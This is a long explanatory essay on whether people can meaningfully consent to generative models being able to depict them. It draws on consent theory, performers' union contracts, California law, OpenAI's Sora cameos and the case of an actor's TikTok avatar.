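# Can People Meaningfully Consent to Being Representable by Generative Models?

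## What it means to be representable, and what consent requires

A generative model is a computer system, trained on many examples, that produces new images, video, sound or text on request. Many of these models can produce convincing pictures or speech of real people. A person is *representable* by a model if it can depict them recognisably when asked. Many representable people never agreed to this. The debate is over whether they could have agreed meaningfully, which would require them to understand the model's ability well enough to accept it, and to be able to limit or withdraw their consent afterwards.

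Suppose a nurse has about a dozen photographs online, most of them on her own social media profile and a couple on her hospital's website. A film actor has tens of thousands of pictures in circulation, many with his name in the caption, along with hours of recorded speech. Image models in 2026 can depict both of them, but by different means, which affect what each person could be agreeing to.

### How a model depicts a particular person

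Many image models use a method called diffusion, which *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes as adding noise to pictures and learning to reverse the process. During training, software covers a captioned picture with random noise and adjusts the model to get better at removing it, using the caption as a guide. The software repeats this across the training set, which for early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, held 2.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters, which link words to visual patterns.

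Voice models work similarly. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a family of models trained on over 5 million hours of speech in ten languages. Software divides the speech into short coded units, 12.5 or 25 per second, and the model learns to predict which units go with a given text. Another component, trained alongside the model, represents a speaker's voice as a set of numbers. With three seconds of recording, the model can then read any text aloud in that voice. The team released the models for anyone to download.

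*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) observes that a model trained on pictures of many different people tends to produce average or indistinct faces. Something therefore has to direct the model to a particular person, and this can happen in three ways.

If the training data held enough captioned pictures of the actor, a user only has to type his name to generate his likeness. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of images needed, called the imitation threshold, at 200 to 600 for older versions of Stable Diffusion. Imitation here means producing a new picture of a recognisable person, not copying a particular training photograph. The nurse has only a dozen pictures, far below the threshold.

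She is just as exposed as he is to a reference input, which is a photograph or recording that the user supplies with the request. The model carries the face or voice into the new output, even if her pictures were never in the training data. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes leading commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, as working out the person's identity afresh from the supplied pictures at each request. Ren, Zhang and Xia find that the likeness still drifts over repeated edits, or when the person is small in the frame, though their company, Phota Labs, offers a product meant to fix this. Sometimes the user does not need to find a photograph. When Meta launched its Muse image tool in July 2026, people could generate pictures of someone by tagging that person's public Instagram profile, and Meta had opted in every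 public profile by default (TechSpot, *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you*, 2026). The talent agency CAA soon joined the critics (Ray, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, 2026).

The remaining route is an adapter, a small add-on file that lets an existing model generate images of a new person. Most people who make one use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which requires a model whose parameters people can download. LoRA leaves the original table of parameters W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. Hawkins and colleagues report that this can take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a good home computer, and that the people targeted include Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The nurse has slightly fewer than 20 public photographs, but one holiday album from a friend would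 make up the difference.

Whichever route a user takes, the result has to be recognisable, and that depends on who is looking. A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them, chiefly face, body and voice. Bariach and colleagues, who consider only pictures, reviewed a century and a half of court cases and concluded that no objective trait determines whether a picture is someone's likeness. It counts as one if viewers would think it shows that person or seriously wonder whether it does. Software can score how closely two faces match, but Ren and colleagues warn that the score may not agree with what people see, so for part of their study they accepted judgements only from the subjects and people who know them personally. Far fewer people would recognise the nurse than the actor, but those few hundred patients, colleagues and relatives are the people whose opinion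 of her she has most reason to care about.

### Four things a person might permit

If someone asks the actor whether he consents to being representable, it is unclear what he would be permitting. He might be letting a developer train a model on his pictures and recordings. He might be letting the developer have a model that can depict him as a result, and offer it to the public. He might be letting a user make a particular output, such as a picture of him in a dentist's chair. Or he might be letting somebody publish that output.

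Consent is normally directed at what somebody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives its form as A consenting to B's doing something to A, under a certain description of the act. A model's ability to depict someone is not an act, so consent to being representable has to mean consent to things people do about that ability, such as building it into the model, leaving it there or selling access to it. It is far from obvious that those acts wrong a person whom no user ever asks the model to depict, and much of the disagreement is about whether they do.

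The line between making an output and publishing it is easier to draw. Bariach and colleagues argue that most of the harms they catalogue arise only on distribution, since the person who made the picture knows it is fake. Their claim allows for exceptions, and a nurse who learned that a colleague had been making sexual pictures of her for his own use would probably feel harmed even if he never shared them.

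### What consent does, and what it needs

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Heidi Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) drew attention to how strange it is that a person can remove a barrier to what others may do just by deciding to. In her best-known list of examples, quoted in Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and the commercial taking of a name and likeness into a biography. But as the legal theorist Dempsey describes it, valid consent means only that the act no longer wrongs *the consenting person*. If an actor agrees to appear in a faked video endorsing a candidate he has never heard of, the deceived voters still have a complaint even though he does not.

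Philosophers and lawyers worked out the usual conditions of valid consent mainly for medicine, where a mistake can do serious harm. One condition is capacity, which means that the person must be able to understand the decision and make it. The nurse and the actor both have this capacity, unlike a small child.

Another is information, though the standard is lower than people often suppose. Manson (2018), in *The Scope of Consent*, points out that nobody knows everything about the act they permit. A patient can validly consent to a blood test without knowing that the syringe came from Scotland. She needs the information that bears on her decision. Medical law has identified that information by what professionals customarily disclose, by what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or by what the particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. Under either patient-centred test,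 the nurse would surely need to know whether strangers could use a model to make nude images of her and whether anyone could stop them, but not how many parameters the model has. Telling her may not be enough, since many writers hold that the purpose of disclosure is understanding.

Consent must also be voluntary. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they agree. Suppose a studio will give the actor a part only if he lets it scan his face and keep the scan. If he had no claim to the part, this is a hard bargain but not, strictly, coercion. Some philosophers still think consent is less voluntary when every alternative is bad. On that view, the consent of an extra who is behind on the rent could be less voluntary than a star's.

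Consent also requires that the person actually give it. She can do so silently, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm, but only because everybody involved understands the gesture. The nurse who left her profile public under a default setting she had never heard of made no such gesture. Defenders of defaults sometimes speak of presumed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of this phrase, that she has presumably agreed and that she presumably would have agreed if asked. The first goes too far. The second is at least coherent, but it is a guess about the nurse that needs evidence about what people like her want.

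Every consent has a scope, which Dougherty defines in *The Scope of Consent* (2021) as the range of actions the person permits. He argues that certain evidence about how to interpret the consent determines this range, and that this evidence is more public than the person's private thoughts. A scope can be very wide without being unlimited. Manson gives the example of a request for five red apples, which any five red apples will satisfy but green ones will not. He applies the point to biobanks, which store human tissue that scientists reuse for studies nobody had planned when the donors signed. A donor can permit research in general without knowing which research, and without permitting the sale of her data to an insurer. Likewise, an actor who lets a studio use his digital replica, a realistic computer-made imitation of him, to finish one film permits hundreds of shots he cannot foresee,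 but does not permit its use in a shampoo advertisement. Manson adds that *informed* consent, in medical ethics, requires more specific information than bare consent. It is disputed whether "anything any user may request" has the kind of boundary a scope needs.

The last condition, the possibility of withdrawal, is the least settled. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, discusses a woman who told her boyfriend to push her off a canyon swing if she lost her nerve. On the edge, she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway. Sun argues that he wronged her, because consent over one's body must always be revocable; people cannot give up their future selves' ability to protect their own bodies. Consent over property is different, since someone who has given a present cannot demand it back. Sun does not say which kind of consent applies to a likeness, and a likeness seems to involve both,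 since the nurse's face is part of her body but the actor sells pictures of his for a living. In practice, withdrawing consent changes what others are permitted to do, but if the model can still depict the nurse afterwards, she has to rely on them to respect her withdrawal.

These conditions apply more strictly in some cases than in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent increases with the risk of an intervention and with how private a part of the body it touches. By the same reasoning, consent for a cartoon of the nurse in a colleague's leaving card can be much less robust than consent for a realistic nude.

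### Why one permission does not carry the others

Consent covers particular acts by particular people, so permission for one of the four things rarely extends to the others. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system on the understanding that it will narrate audiobooks. The same model could later produce hate speech or financial advice in that voice. The actor agreed to the training, and to the model's ability to imitate their voice for audiobooks, but said nothing about those other outputs.

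Refusals do not carry over either. Suppose the nurse objects to training and the developer leaves out every picture of her. A colleague can still upload one from the hospital website and ask for whatever the tool allows. If she agrees to a picture of herself as an astronaut for that leaving card, she has permitted one output for a small audience, and a colleague who posts it on a public page exceeds that permission. Consent to publish a specified picture does normally include consent to make it, but this does not settle whether the studio that built an adapter for the actor's last film may keep the file for the sequel.

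The person asked for consent may not be the person depicted. In March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI let users of its Sora video generator upload pictures of people only after attesting that those people had consented. That rule concerns a particular output and relies on the uploader's word.

There are roughly four views on what all this requires of developers and users. Some hold that people can validly consent to being representable, and that developers must obtain that consent first. Others, including Pistilli and Trevelin, hold that nobody can meaningfully consent to such an open-ended range of outputs. A third view is that a model's ability to depict someone doesn't itself require permission, and that consent is needed only for particular depictions. Finally, some think it is enough to let people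 opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post about the launch of an image generator, describes this approach for public figures.

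## The view that consent can be given and must come first

Performers' unions, talent agencies and some legislators hold that nobody should generate a person's likeness without first getting their consent, and that people are quite capable of giving it. They argue that people who see an actor recommending a pill assume that he recommends it, and will think less of him if the pill is useless. Whoever generates the recommendation is therefore using his reputation among everyone who recognises him. The South Korean actor Simon Lee found his likeness on TikTok and Instagram, presented as a surgeon and a gynaecologist and promoting dubious cures. He had licensed his image to a marketing company, and he said in AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025) that "a nice advertisement" would have been fine. He objected to how his image was used, and a permission can in principle specify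 the use.

On this view, permission has to come first because a right to complain afterwards is worth much less. The nurse may never see a picture that her colleagues pass around, but the person who wants the picture knows about it in advance and could ask her.

None of this calls for a ban. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that the union, which represents American film, television and radio performers, wanted guardrails around AI in the contract that followed its 2023 strike, and that a ban might have backfired. It sought control for each performer over when and how a producer uses a replica. Whether anyone can describe such uses precisely enough in advance is partly a practical question, and the union's contracts are the best place to look for an answer.

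### A licence, clause by clause

The most detailed example is the 2025 advertising contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) negotiated with a committee representing American advertisers and their agencies. The two sides use "digital replica" in an unusual sense, to mean a computer program, made from a performer's voice, image or performance, that can generate performances the person never gave. A performer who consents is therefore permitting the ability to generate new performances, as well as particular pictures.

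A performer permits the creation and the use of her replica separately. Producers must fill in SAG-AFTRA's Digital Replica Rider, which has one set of boxes for creating the replica and another for using it, followed by a table in which the producer describes each use. If the table is blank, the producer may use the replica only for the kinds of editing that advertisers were already doing. A performer can thus agree to become representable by this one program while permitting almost no use of it.

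The description of uses must be "reasonably specific", giving a performer about as much information as she would get at a casting or audition, where she might see a script or storyboard. In the contract's worked example, a performer agrees that her replica may float in a yogurt advertisement to represent the product's lightness. The advertiser may then generate her flying or riding a magic carpet, but needs fresh consent to show her meditating on a mountain or to use her voice alone. New advertisements must be for the same advertiser and product line. Changing the colour of her shirt needs no further consent, but changing her hair colour or accent does, as does nudity or anything that could offend a reasonable person.

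Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* criticized vague language in the union's summary of its 2023 film and television deal, singling out the phrase "reasonably specific description". The union replies that an arbitrator has enough legal precedent to require real detail. The yogurt example supports the union, at least for advertising, because anyone can tell that the mountain falls outside what she agreed to, as with Manson's apples.

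The permission also expires. An advertiser can normally use an advertisement for 24 months, starting shortly after filming begins, and must start producing any new one with the replica within that period. The performer can ask for a copy of each result but has no right to approve it. If she agreed to be shown floating and dislikes how it looks, she has no grounds for complaint under the standard terms, though she can negotiate better ones.

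She normally receives one and a half times the minimum session fee for each advertisement in which the replica does work she would otherwise have done in person. She also receives the usual fees for showing the advertisement, such as $10,000 for a year on streaming platforms. These fees depend on where and for how long it runs, so the agreement also accounts for the size of the audience.

The contract's least generous terms concern ending the licence early. A strike suspends every consent to new performances, but a performer who changes her mind has to wait for the period to end. In Sun's terms, the union has treated a likeness more like leased property than like a body. When the producer's right to keep the replica expires, the producer must delete every copy and certify within 90 days that it has done so, although it keeps the finished advertisements. Each extension requires the performer's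 written consent and lasts at most 24 months. The producer can realistically promise deletion because the replica is a separate program, much as an adapter is a separate file.

Two further clauses deal with general-purpose models. The union, not the individual performer, decides whether producers may use recordings made under the contract to train a generative model. But a producer who types a performer's name into such a model, or uploads her picture, to create an artificial performer for an advertisement must get her consent and pay her at least a session fee, even if the resulting face is not recognisably hers. Together, these terms cover training, building the ability to represent a performer, making an output and publishing it.

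Film and television actors have less say over training. Their 2023 contract left it out. Members ratified a four-year successor in June 2026 with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections* (2026), but it adds little on training. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio that licenses performances to an outside company for training a commercial model must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, but it does not need anyone's permission. The agreement is stricter on replicas. A replica made from ordinary footage now has the same protections as one made from a scan of the actor, and for films that start shooting from July 2027, a studio needs consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language.

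British performers have moved in the same direction. In November 2026 the actors' union Equity secured collective AI protections for film and television, according to Creamer's *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (2026). *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that under the new terms producers obtain permission for a specific project and no longer "blanket consent" for an actor's replica.

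### California's rule on vague contracts

California has written part of this approach into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill known as AB 2602 on 17 September 2024, according to Proskauer, a law firm. The resulting statute, the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, makes a contract clause about a digital replica unenforceable if three things are all true:

- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
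- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and those uses go beyond the terms of the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a document the person signed, nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas.

The protection is narrower than it first appears because all three conditions must hold. A vague clause can still be enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it. An unrepresented actor who agrees to a precisely described use is also bound, even for a tiny fee, since the statute sets no minimum. The statute applies only to new performances recorded from 2025 onwards, and only to contracts for personal or professional services, so it does not protect a nurse whose colleague uploads her photograph. The original bill, the California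 Legislature's *CA AB2602*, would also have covered clauses letting a company train a generative model on someone's voice and likeness, but the legislature dropped that part.

### Sora's cameos

OpenAI tried to give ordinary users comparable control without lawyers. Its Sora app, launched at the end of September 2025, made shareable ten-second videos. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) describes the original rules. Users could not upload photographs with people in them. To appear in a video, a person made a "cameo" of themselves by following instructions meant to stop impersonators. They could then let friends use it, and the app notified them when somebody did.

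OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* that people could revoke access to their likeness at any time, see every video containing it, including other users' unpublished drafts, and delete any they disliked. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* reported that when OpenAI extended this feature, called cameos, to pets and invented characters, users could set permissions to "only me", people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" after Cameo, a company that sells celebrity video messages, sued over the name.

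This was better than the advertising contract in that a Sora user could withdraw whenever she liked and could see drafts that other people had made of her. But her consent was much less specific. A union performer lists what her replica may do, and anything else needs a new agreement, whereas a Sora user chose who could use her likeness but at first had no comparable way to say for what. After complaints, OpenAI said that people would be able to block subjects such as politics, according to Croma's *OpenAI lets you control how your face appears in Sora 2*, but a user would still have to think of each unwelcome subject in advance. Users were not paid either, although *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article on Sora, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to make money from cameos.

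The clearest failure involved people who had never made a cameo. The model could depict them anyway, and the cameo controls could not protect them. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules prohibited depicting public figures without their consent, but users quickly filled the app with deepfakes of celebrities and political leaders. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted against outlandish videos of some well-known figures, including dead ones, only after an outcry from their families' estates and an actors' union.

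The cameo system no longer exists. OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026, after downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI shut the app and website on 26 April, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for developers' access. Disney, whose planned investment in OpenAI fell through when the app closed, said OpenAI was leaving video generation for other priorities, so the closure is weak evidence about whether people wanted this kind of consent. OpenAI promised to delete users' data permanently, but it also let them export the videos they had made, so someone who appeared in a friend's video would presumably have to ask the friend to delete any exported copy.

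### An actor who regretted it

Scott Jacqmein's case is a harder test because he did agree. Jacqmein, a Dallas actor, let an agency film him in 2024 for an AI avatar that businesses could use in TikTok advertisements. According to The New York Times' *He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok* (2025), he received $750 and a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he had no agent at the time. Advertisers could pick his avatar, "Steve", from a menu at no charge and have it say anything that TikTok's advertising rules allowed. It promoted an insurance marketplace, a horoscope app and a puzzle app, the last in fluent Spanish, which Jacqmein doesn't speak. Acquaintances texted him once or twice a week to say they had seen him.

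Some of his complaints concern uses that he had clearly permitted and then disliked. Others concern terms that he and other performers say they had not understood. They said that the agency had led them to expect royalties and that most of them had thought their avatars would appear only on TikTok. A phrase in the contract about "third parties" apparently allowed TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to offer the avatars in its video-editing app CapCut as well. TikTok said that the contracts stated their terms clearly. Finally, an advertiser used Steve in a YouTube video to sell a "male performance" supplement, apparently in breach of TikTok's own terms. YouTube removed the video when Jacqmein complained.

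The YouTube video doesn't count against consent, since nobody with the right to permit it had done so. The misunderstandings about royalties and CapCut are more serious, because a reasonable person would surely want to know before signing where an avatar will appear and what the performer will earn. If the agency did mislead the performers, their consent was poorly informed on those points, and plainer terms would have fixed the problem.

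He had permitted the remaining advertisements but came to regret them. The OECD's *Actor's Image Used Without Consent in AI-Generated TikTok Ads* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes him as having sold the rights but not given "ongoing consent". This assumes that consent to the use of a likeness must stay revocable. If such consent is more like a lease, he had to wait for the year to end. Simon Lee was in a worse position, since by his account his contract prevented him from having the videos removed at all.

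Regret alone doesn't show that the original consent was invalid. Tracy Fetter, an artist and occasional comedian, did the same work for less than $1,000. She found it "kind of creepy" to watch herself promoting a tree-cutting service, but she was comfortable with her decision and likely to renew. She apparently accepted such terms knowingly, which makes it hard to maintain that nobody could. Her reason is less reassuring, because she had watched technology companies take her paintings and data for years and thought she might as well be paid before they stopped paying anyone. A person who expects companies to take her likeness anyway is in a weak position to refuse, and one purpose of requiring consent first is to change that expectation.

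Better terms would have helped Jacqmein, but the union's probably would not have. Under the advertising contract, each new advertiser would have had to get his agreement to a new description and pay him another fee. TikTok's avatars were free to businesses that might spend as little as $20 a day on advertising. Offering a selection of avatars for free depends on people giving very broad permission in advance. Jeanne Fromer, a law professor at New York University, told the Times that nobody could forecast all the ways a likeness might appear, and that a performer has to be "pretty willing to appear in most contexts".

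A middle course is to let people rule out certain uses in advance. Jacqmein wished he had restricted the products his avatar could promote. TikTok already checked advertisements against its own rules, so it could presumably have checked them against a short list of his. He would still have seen himself in advertisements he found silly, but not in the categories he most wanted to exclude. Most of the fault seems to lie in the terms, but some of the problem would remain with any broad consent, because he could not know how it would feel until it happened.

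California's law probably would not have helped him, even if it governed his contract. He seems to have had neither a lawyer nor a union, but a court might find "advertisements on TikTok" specific enough. It might also doubt that the avatar replaced work he would have done in person, since nobody was going to hire him to perform in Spanish.

### Bargaining power

Jacqmein thought the problem was that companies were "poaching eager new actors who don't have representation". A newcomer who asks for a veto over products can be replaced by another who doesn't. The unions set minimum terms for everyone so that performers cannot undercut each other. This strengthens each performer's consent, partly by limiting what members may agree to. SAG-AFTRA's rules prohibit members from consenting to replica performances in the kinds of work its contracts cover unless the production is under the appropriate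 union contract, and the suspension during strikes applies whether or not a member wants it.

The union acknowledges in its FAQ that a producer may still decline to hire a performer who won't consent to a replica, as it could before the 2023 contract. That contract requires producers to give performers notice, normally 48 hours, and to get a separate signature instead of putting consent in the fine print. The 2026 agreement adds that a producer must have an "articulable business reason" for wanting a scan, but the producer need not volunteer it. An extra who is behind on the rent is therefore better informed than before but still under financial pressure to consent.

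Collective refusal is stronger because a studio can replace one extra who refuses much more easily than it can replace all of them. Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026) reports that Equity's members voted overwhelmingly in a December 2025 indicative ballot to refuse digital scanning. The British agreement came eleven months later, though it would be difficult to prove that the ballot produced it. The nurse has no equivalent power, because she has no studio to bargain with and the people most likely to generate pictures of her are not trying to hire her.

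### What one licence does about other models

A licence binds the parties to it, and sometimes their successors. Under the 2026 film agreement, a studio that sells an actor's replica remains responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. But a licence with one studio does not bind another company whose model learned the actor's face from captioned pictures, or a fan who trains an adapter on stills from the actor's films. Licensed material can also spread beyond the platform it was made for. The Times found TikTok avatars in advertisements on other platforms without the AI label, and anyone who sees such a video can use a frame of it as a reference input.

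SAG-AFTRA acknowledges the limit in its FAQ: "we cannot control companies with whom we don't have a bargaining relationship." This is why unions that write good contracts also want legislation. SAG-AFTRA members' open letter supporting the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas, had drawn 16,000 signatures by June 2026 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*).

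Extending the principle to every model would demand more than better licences. Developers could handle pictures that users supply as Sora's first version did, by rejecting photographs of people and generating only those who have verified their identity and agreed. That rule also stops a father from making an astronaut video from a photograph of his daughter, and within about six months OpenAI had relaxed it and was taking the uploader's word. For people whom a model can depict by name, the developer would have to identify them and ask before training, or reliably prevent the model from depicting those who had not agreed. Neither approach works well for models that people download and run on their own computers, because no company can check there whether the nurse agreed.

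## The view that no one can validly consent to an open-ended ability

Performers' contracts describe uses in advance. Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, doubt that any description could cover everything a generative model might produce. They argue that people can agree to the use of their data for training, but cannot meaningfully agree to the many outputs it may later make possible, or to how far those outputs spread. They call this the "consent gap".

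Pistilli and Trevelin start from the premise that consent normally has limits a person can see. A patient, for example, agrees to a known operation by known staff at a known time, with a reasonable idea of the outcome and a chance to call it off. They argue that generative models remove these limits, and they divide the argument into a scope problem, a temporality problem and an "autonomy trap".

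### Scope, time and autonomy

Part of the scope problem is that companies often don't ask for consent. Clearview AI built a facial recognition tool from billions of online photographs without telling the people in them. That is a serious complaint, but it doesn't show that those people couldn't have consented if asked.

The more ambitious claim is about people who did agree, such as the voice actor who recorded for audiobooks. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that a better explanation wouldn't have prepared him for what the model might produce in his voice. Most people could not follow the technical details, even developers cannot predict particular outputs, and there are too many possible outputs to describe. They also doubt that consent to training a generative model can meet the standard in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires consent to be specific, informed and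 unambiguous.

The temporality problem is that a person consents once to something that may continue for decades. Removing someone's influence from a trained model is difficult, so withdrawing consent may change little. Developers also keep training and adapting the model. A company that takes it over may not have the original dataset, and without that data it can't find the people to ask for consent again. Outputs that users post online can also become training data for other models. Pistilli and Trevelin call the weakening link between the original permission and these later uses "consent decay".

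Some of these problems are reasons to shorten permissions rather than abandon them. SAG-AFTRA's advertising contract already has an end date and a duty to delete. If a stranger's model learns the actor's voice from published audiobooks, his consent hasn't weakened, because it never covered that stranger. Still, he would want to know about this risk before signing, and neither he nor the publisher could say how large it is.

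People value consent because it gives them control over their own lives, but in the autonomy trap, according to Pistilli and Trevelin, agreeing reduces the control they will have later. Someone who shares her financial history may help build the system that refuses her a loan. In a second example, which unlike the first is about likeness, someone who shares his voice may find that a synthetic version of him expresses opinions he rejects, and that listeners attribute them to him.

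But losing later options can't be enough to invalidate consent. A person can validly consent to publishing a frank memoir, even though she also loses control over what others think of her and can't make her readers forget it. The argument needs another premise, perhaps that people must be able to speak for themselves to protect any of their other interests. Sun's view that nobody can give up their future self's ability to protect their body might then extend to their voice. That would rule out a permanent, unlimited grant of the actor's voice, but not a time-limited licence.

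### Consent at the scale of the web

This argument builds on older work about personal data. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, used the term "privacy self-management" for the usual legal approach, which gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the risks and benefits of each disclosure. He argued that even careful people cannot do this, because too many organisations hold their data and many harms arise only when someone combines data that different organisations collected over time.

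Each of the nurse's photographs, for example, is harmless, but together with those in her friend's holiday album they are enough to train an adapter. She may have agreed to each picture, but no one ever asked her whether strangers should be able to generate new ones.

Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, goes further and argues that most privacy consent is a fiction. American companies typically post a notice and treat silence as agreement, although silence doesn't show what people want. European law requires an active yes, but people click "accept" to make the banner go away, and more frequent requests make this worse. Broader requests create a different problem, which Solove illustrates with an American law that used to require a customer's consent each time a company disclosed what she had watched. After Netflix lobbied against this, Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything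 she watched for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people asked about one film will think about that film, whereas people who give blanket consent may forget that they would rather keep some films private. A standing permission to generate any picture of someone has the same weakness, and it also covers pictures of things she hasn't done.

Solove limits his argument about murky consent to everyday dealings with apps, shops and websites, and he accepts that clear consent is possible in some circumstances. The nurse scrolling through a photo app's terms is close to his central case, but an actor whose agent spends a week negotiating a replica rider is not. His argument is therefore a weaker objection to the performers' unions than to the average consent screen.

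### What other people's consent does to a refusal

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a problem that better consent screens would not solve. The American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Its analysts looked at the few who had signed up to its baby shower registry, worked out what was distinctive about their shopping, and searched for the same pattern in everyone else's purchases. Their disclosures exposed other customers who had kept their pregnancies private. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". The more representative the people who consent are, the less it matters to the company whether anyone else refuses.

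Something similar happens with faces. A model learns from many people's pictures how faces look at different angles and in different light, and it can apply this to a single photograph of the nurse.

The comparison is limited because Target could estimate that a woman was pregnant without her disclosing it, whereas an image model can't work out what the nurse looks like from other people's faces. If she isn't in the training data, somebody has to supply her picture, and a rule could require her consent at that point. The minority argument therefore shows that refusing to take part in training is poor protection, but not that consent could never protect her.

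### Does consent require foresight?

The scope problem depends on how much a person has to foresee. If she has to foresee every result, nobody can consent to being representable, or to much else. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. On their account, a person who consents waives particular obligations that others have towards her. She needs to understand which obligations she is waiving, which she can do without foreseeing every result. Pistilli and Trevelin similarly suggest that treating consent as a waiver of normal expectations may suit AI better than treating it as an exercise of autonomy.

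The number of possible outputs matters less than they imply, because a very wide permission can still have a boundary, as with Manson's apples. The problem is that "anything any user may request" covers very different *kinds* of act, with very different risks.

A developer might tell the nurse that strangers will be able to make realistic videos of her doing anything its filters fail to block, that some of these may be sexual or fraudulent, and that it may be unable to recall them. She can understand all of that and still have no idea how likely the worst outcomes are for her, since they depend on filters that nobody has written yet and on people she hasn't met. Solove counts the ability to assess costs and benefits as part of meaningful consent, and by that standard hers would be doubtful. The consent of many volunteers in the first human trial of a drug would be doubtful for the same reason,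 so in medicine someone else examines the risks before volunteers are asked to take part.

Sometimes a person wants the ability to be open-ended. Suppose the actor is about to lose his voice to throat surgery and has a company build a model of it. He wants to be able to say anything with it, because he can't list in advance everything he will want to say for the rest of his life. Although this model is as open-ended as any other, his consent seems valid, presumably because he will be the one making the requests. If so, the difficulty lies in giving an open-ended ability to other people, whose purposes he can't know or control.

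A vague permission may cover less than its wording suggests. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of someone who lets a friend stay in her summer home without saying whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. One theory is that the permission covers what the owner privately intended, and another is that it covers what she successfully communicated. Dougherty rejects both in *The Scope of Consent* and argues that it depends on evidence, including evidence the friend has a duty to seek out. This might include customs about guests, what the two have said before and what the friend knows about the owner. The friend needs better evidence when a misunderstanding would do more damage, and sometimes has to ask.

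On this account, a Sora user who let everyone use her likeness had probably permitted a video of herself riding a giant snail, but probably not one of herself confessing to a crime, at least if it was realistic enough to fool her employer. The account also implies that a user may have permitted more than she wanted. In another of Woodard's examples, the homeowner says "Please, bring your dog!" believing it is a golden retriever, when it is a Labrador. She has permitted the Labrador, even if she privately wanted no Labradors in the house. Similarly, a user who chose "everyone" while privately meaning "my friends" may have given permission to everyone.

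Woodard objects that this theory requires so much interpretation that it would be hard to settle real disputes with it. The objection is even more serious for generative models. A stranger who types a request has usually not seen what the nurse agreed to, knows nothing about her and has no way to ask her. The company running the model would have to interpret her consent for all its users, so it matters how well the company does this.

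### The comparison with biobanks

The tissue donors whom Manson discusses face a similar problem. Many biobanks, including UK Biobank, ask them for *broad consent*, a single permission for future research that the form doesn't specify. Since a 2018 revision, American rules for federally supported research have also allowed it, according to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*. Broad consent differs from *blanket consent*, which puts no restrictions on what happens to the samples later, as *‘It is an entrustment’* explains.

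Under broad consent, an ethics committee usually checks that each new use falls within what the donors agreed to. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* says the core conditions include keeping an administrative framework in place and ensuring that new research doesn't change the collection's overall aims or governance. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance instead of directly to research. The donor decides whether to trust a committee, which should include some participants, with decisions that she can't make in advance.

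Some critics say that broad consent is too unspecific to be valid, or that convenience for researchers is a bad reason to lower the standard. Others point out that donors' values may change. *Ethical aspects of human biobanks*, a review, found that most authors supported a right to withdraw but disagreed about what donors could take back and at what stage. Broad consent is still the most developed example of people agreeing to uses they cannot foresee, and a reasonable defence of it is that someone independent looks at those uses when they arise.

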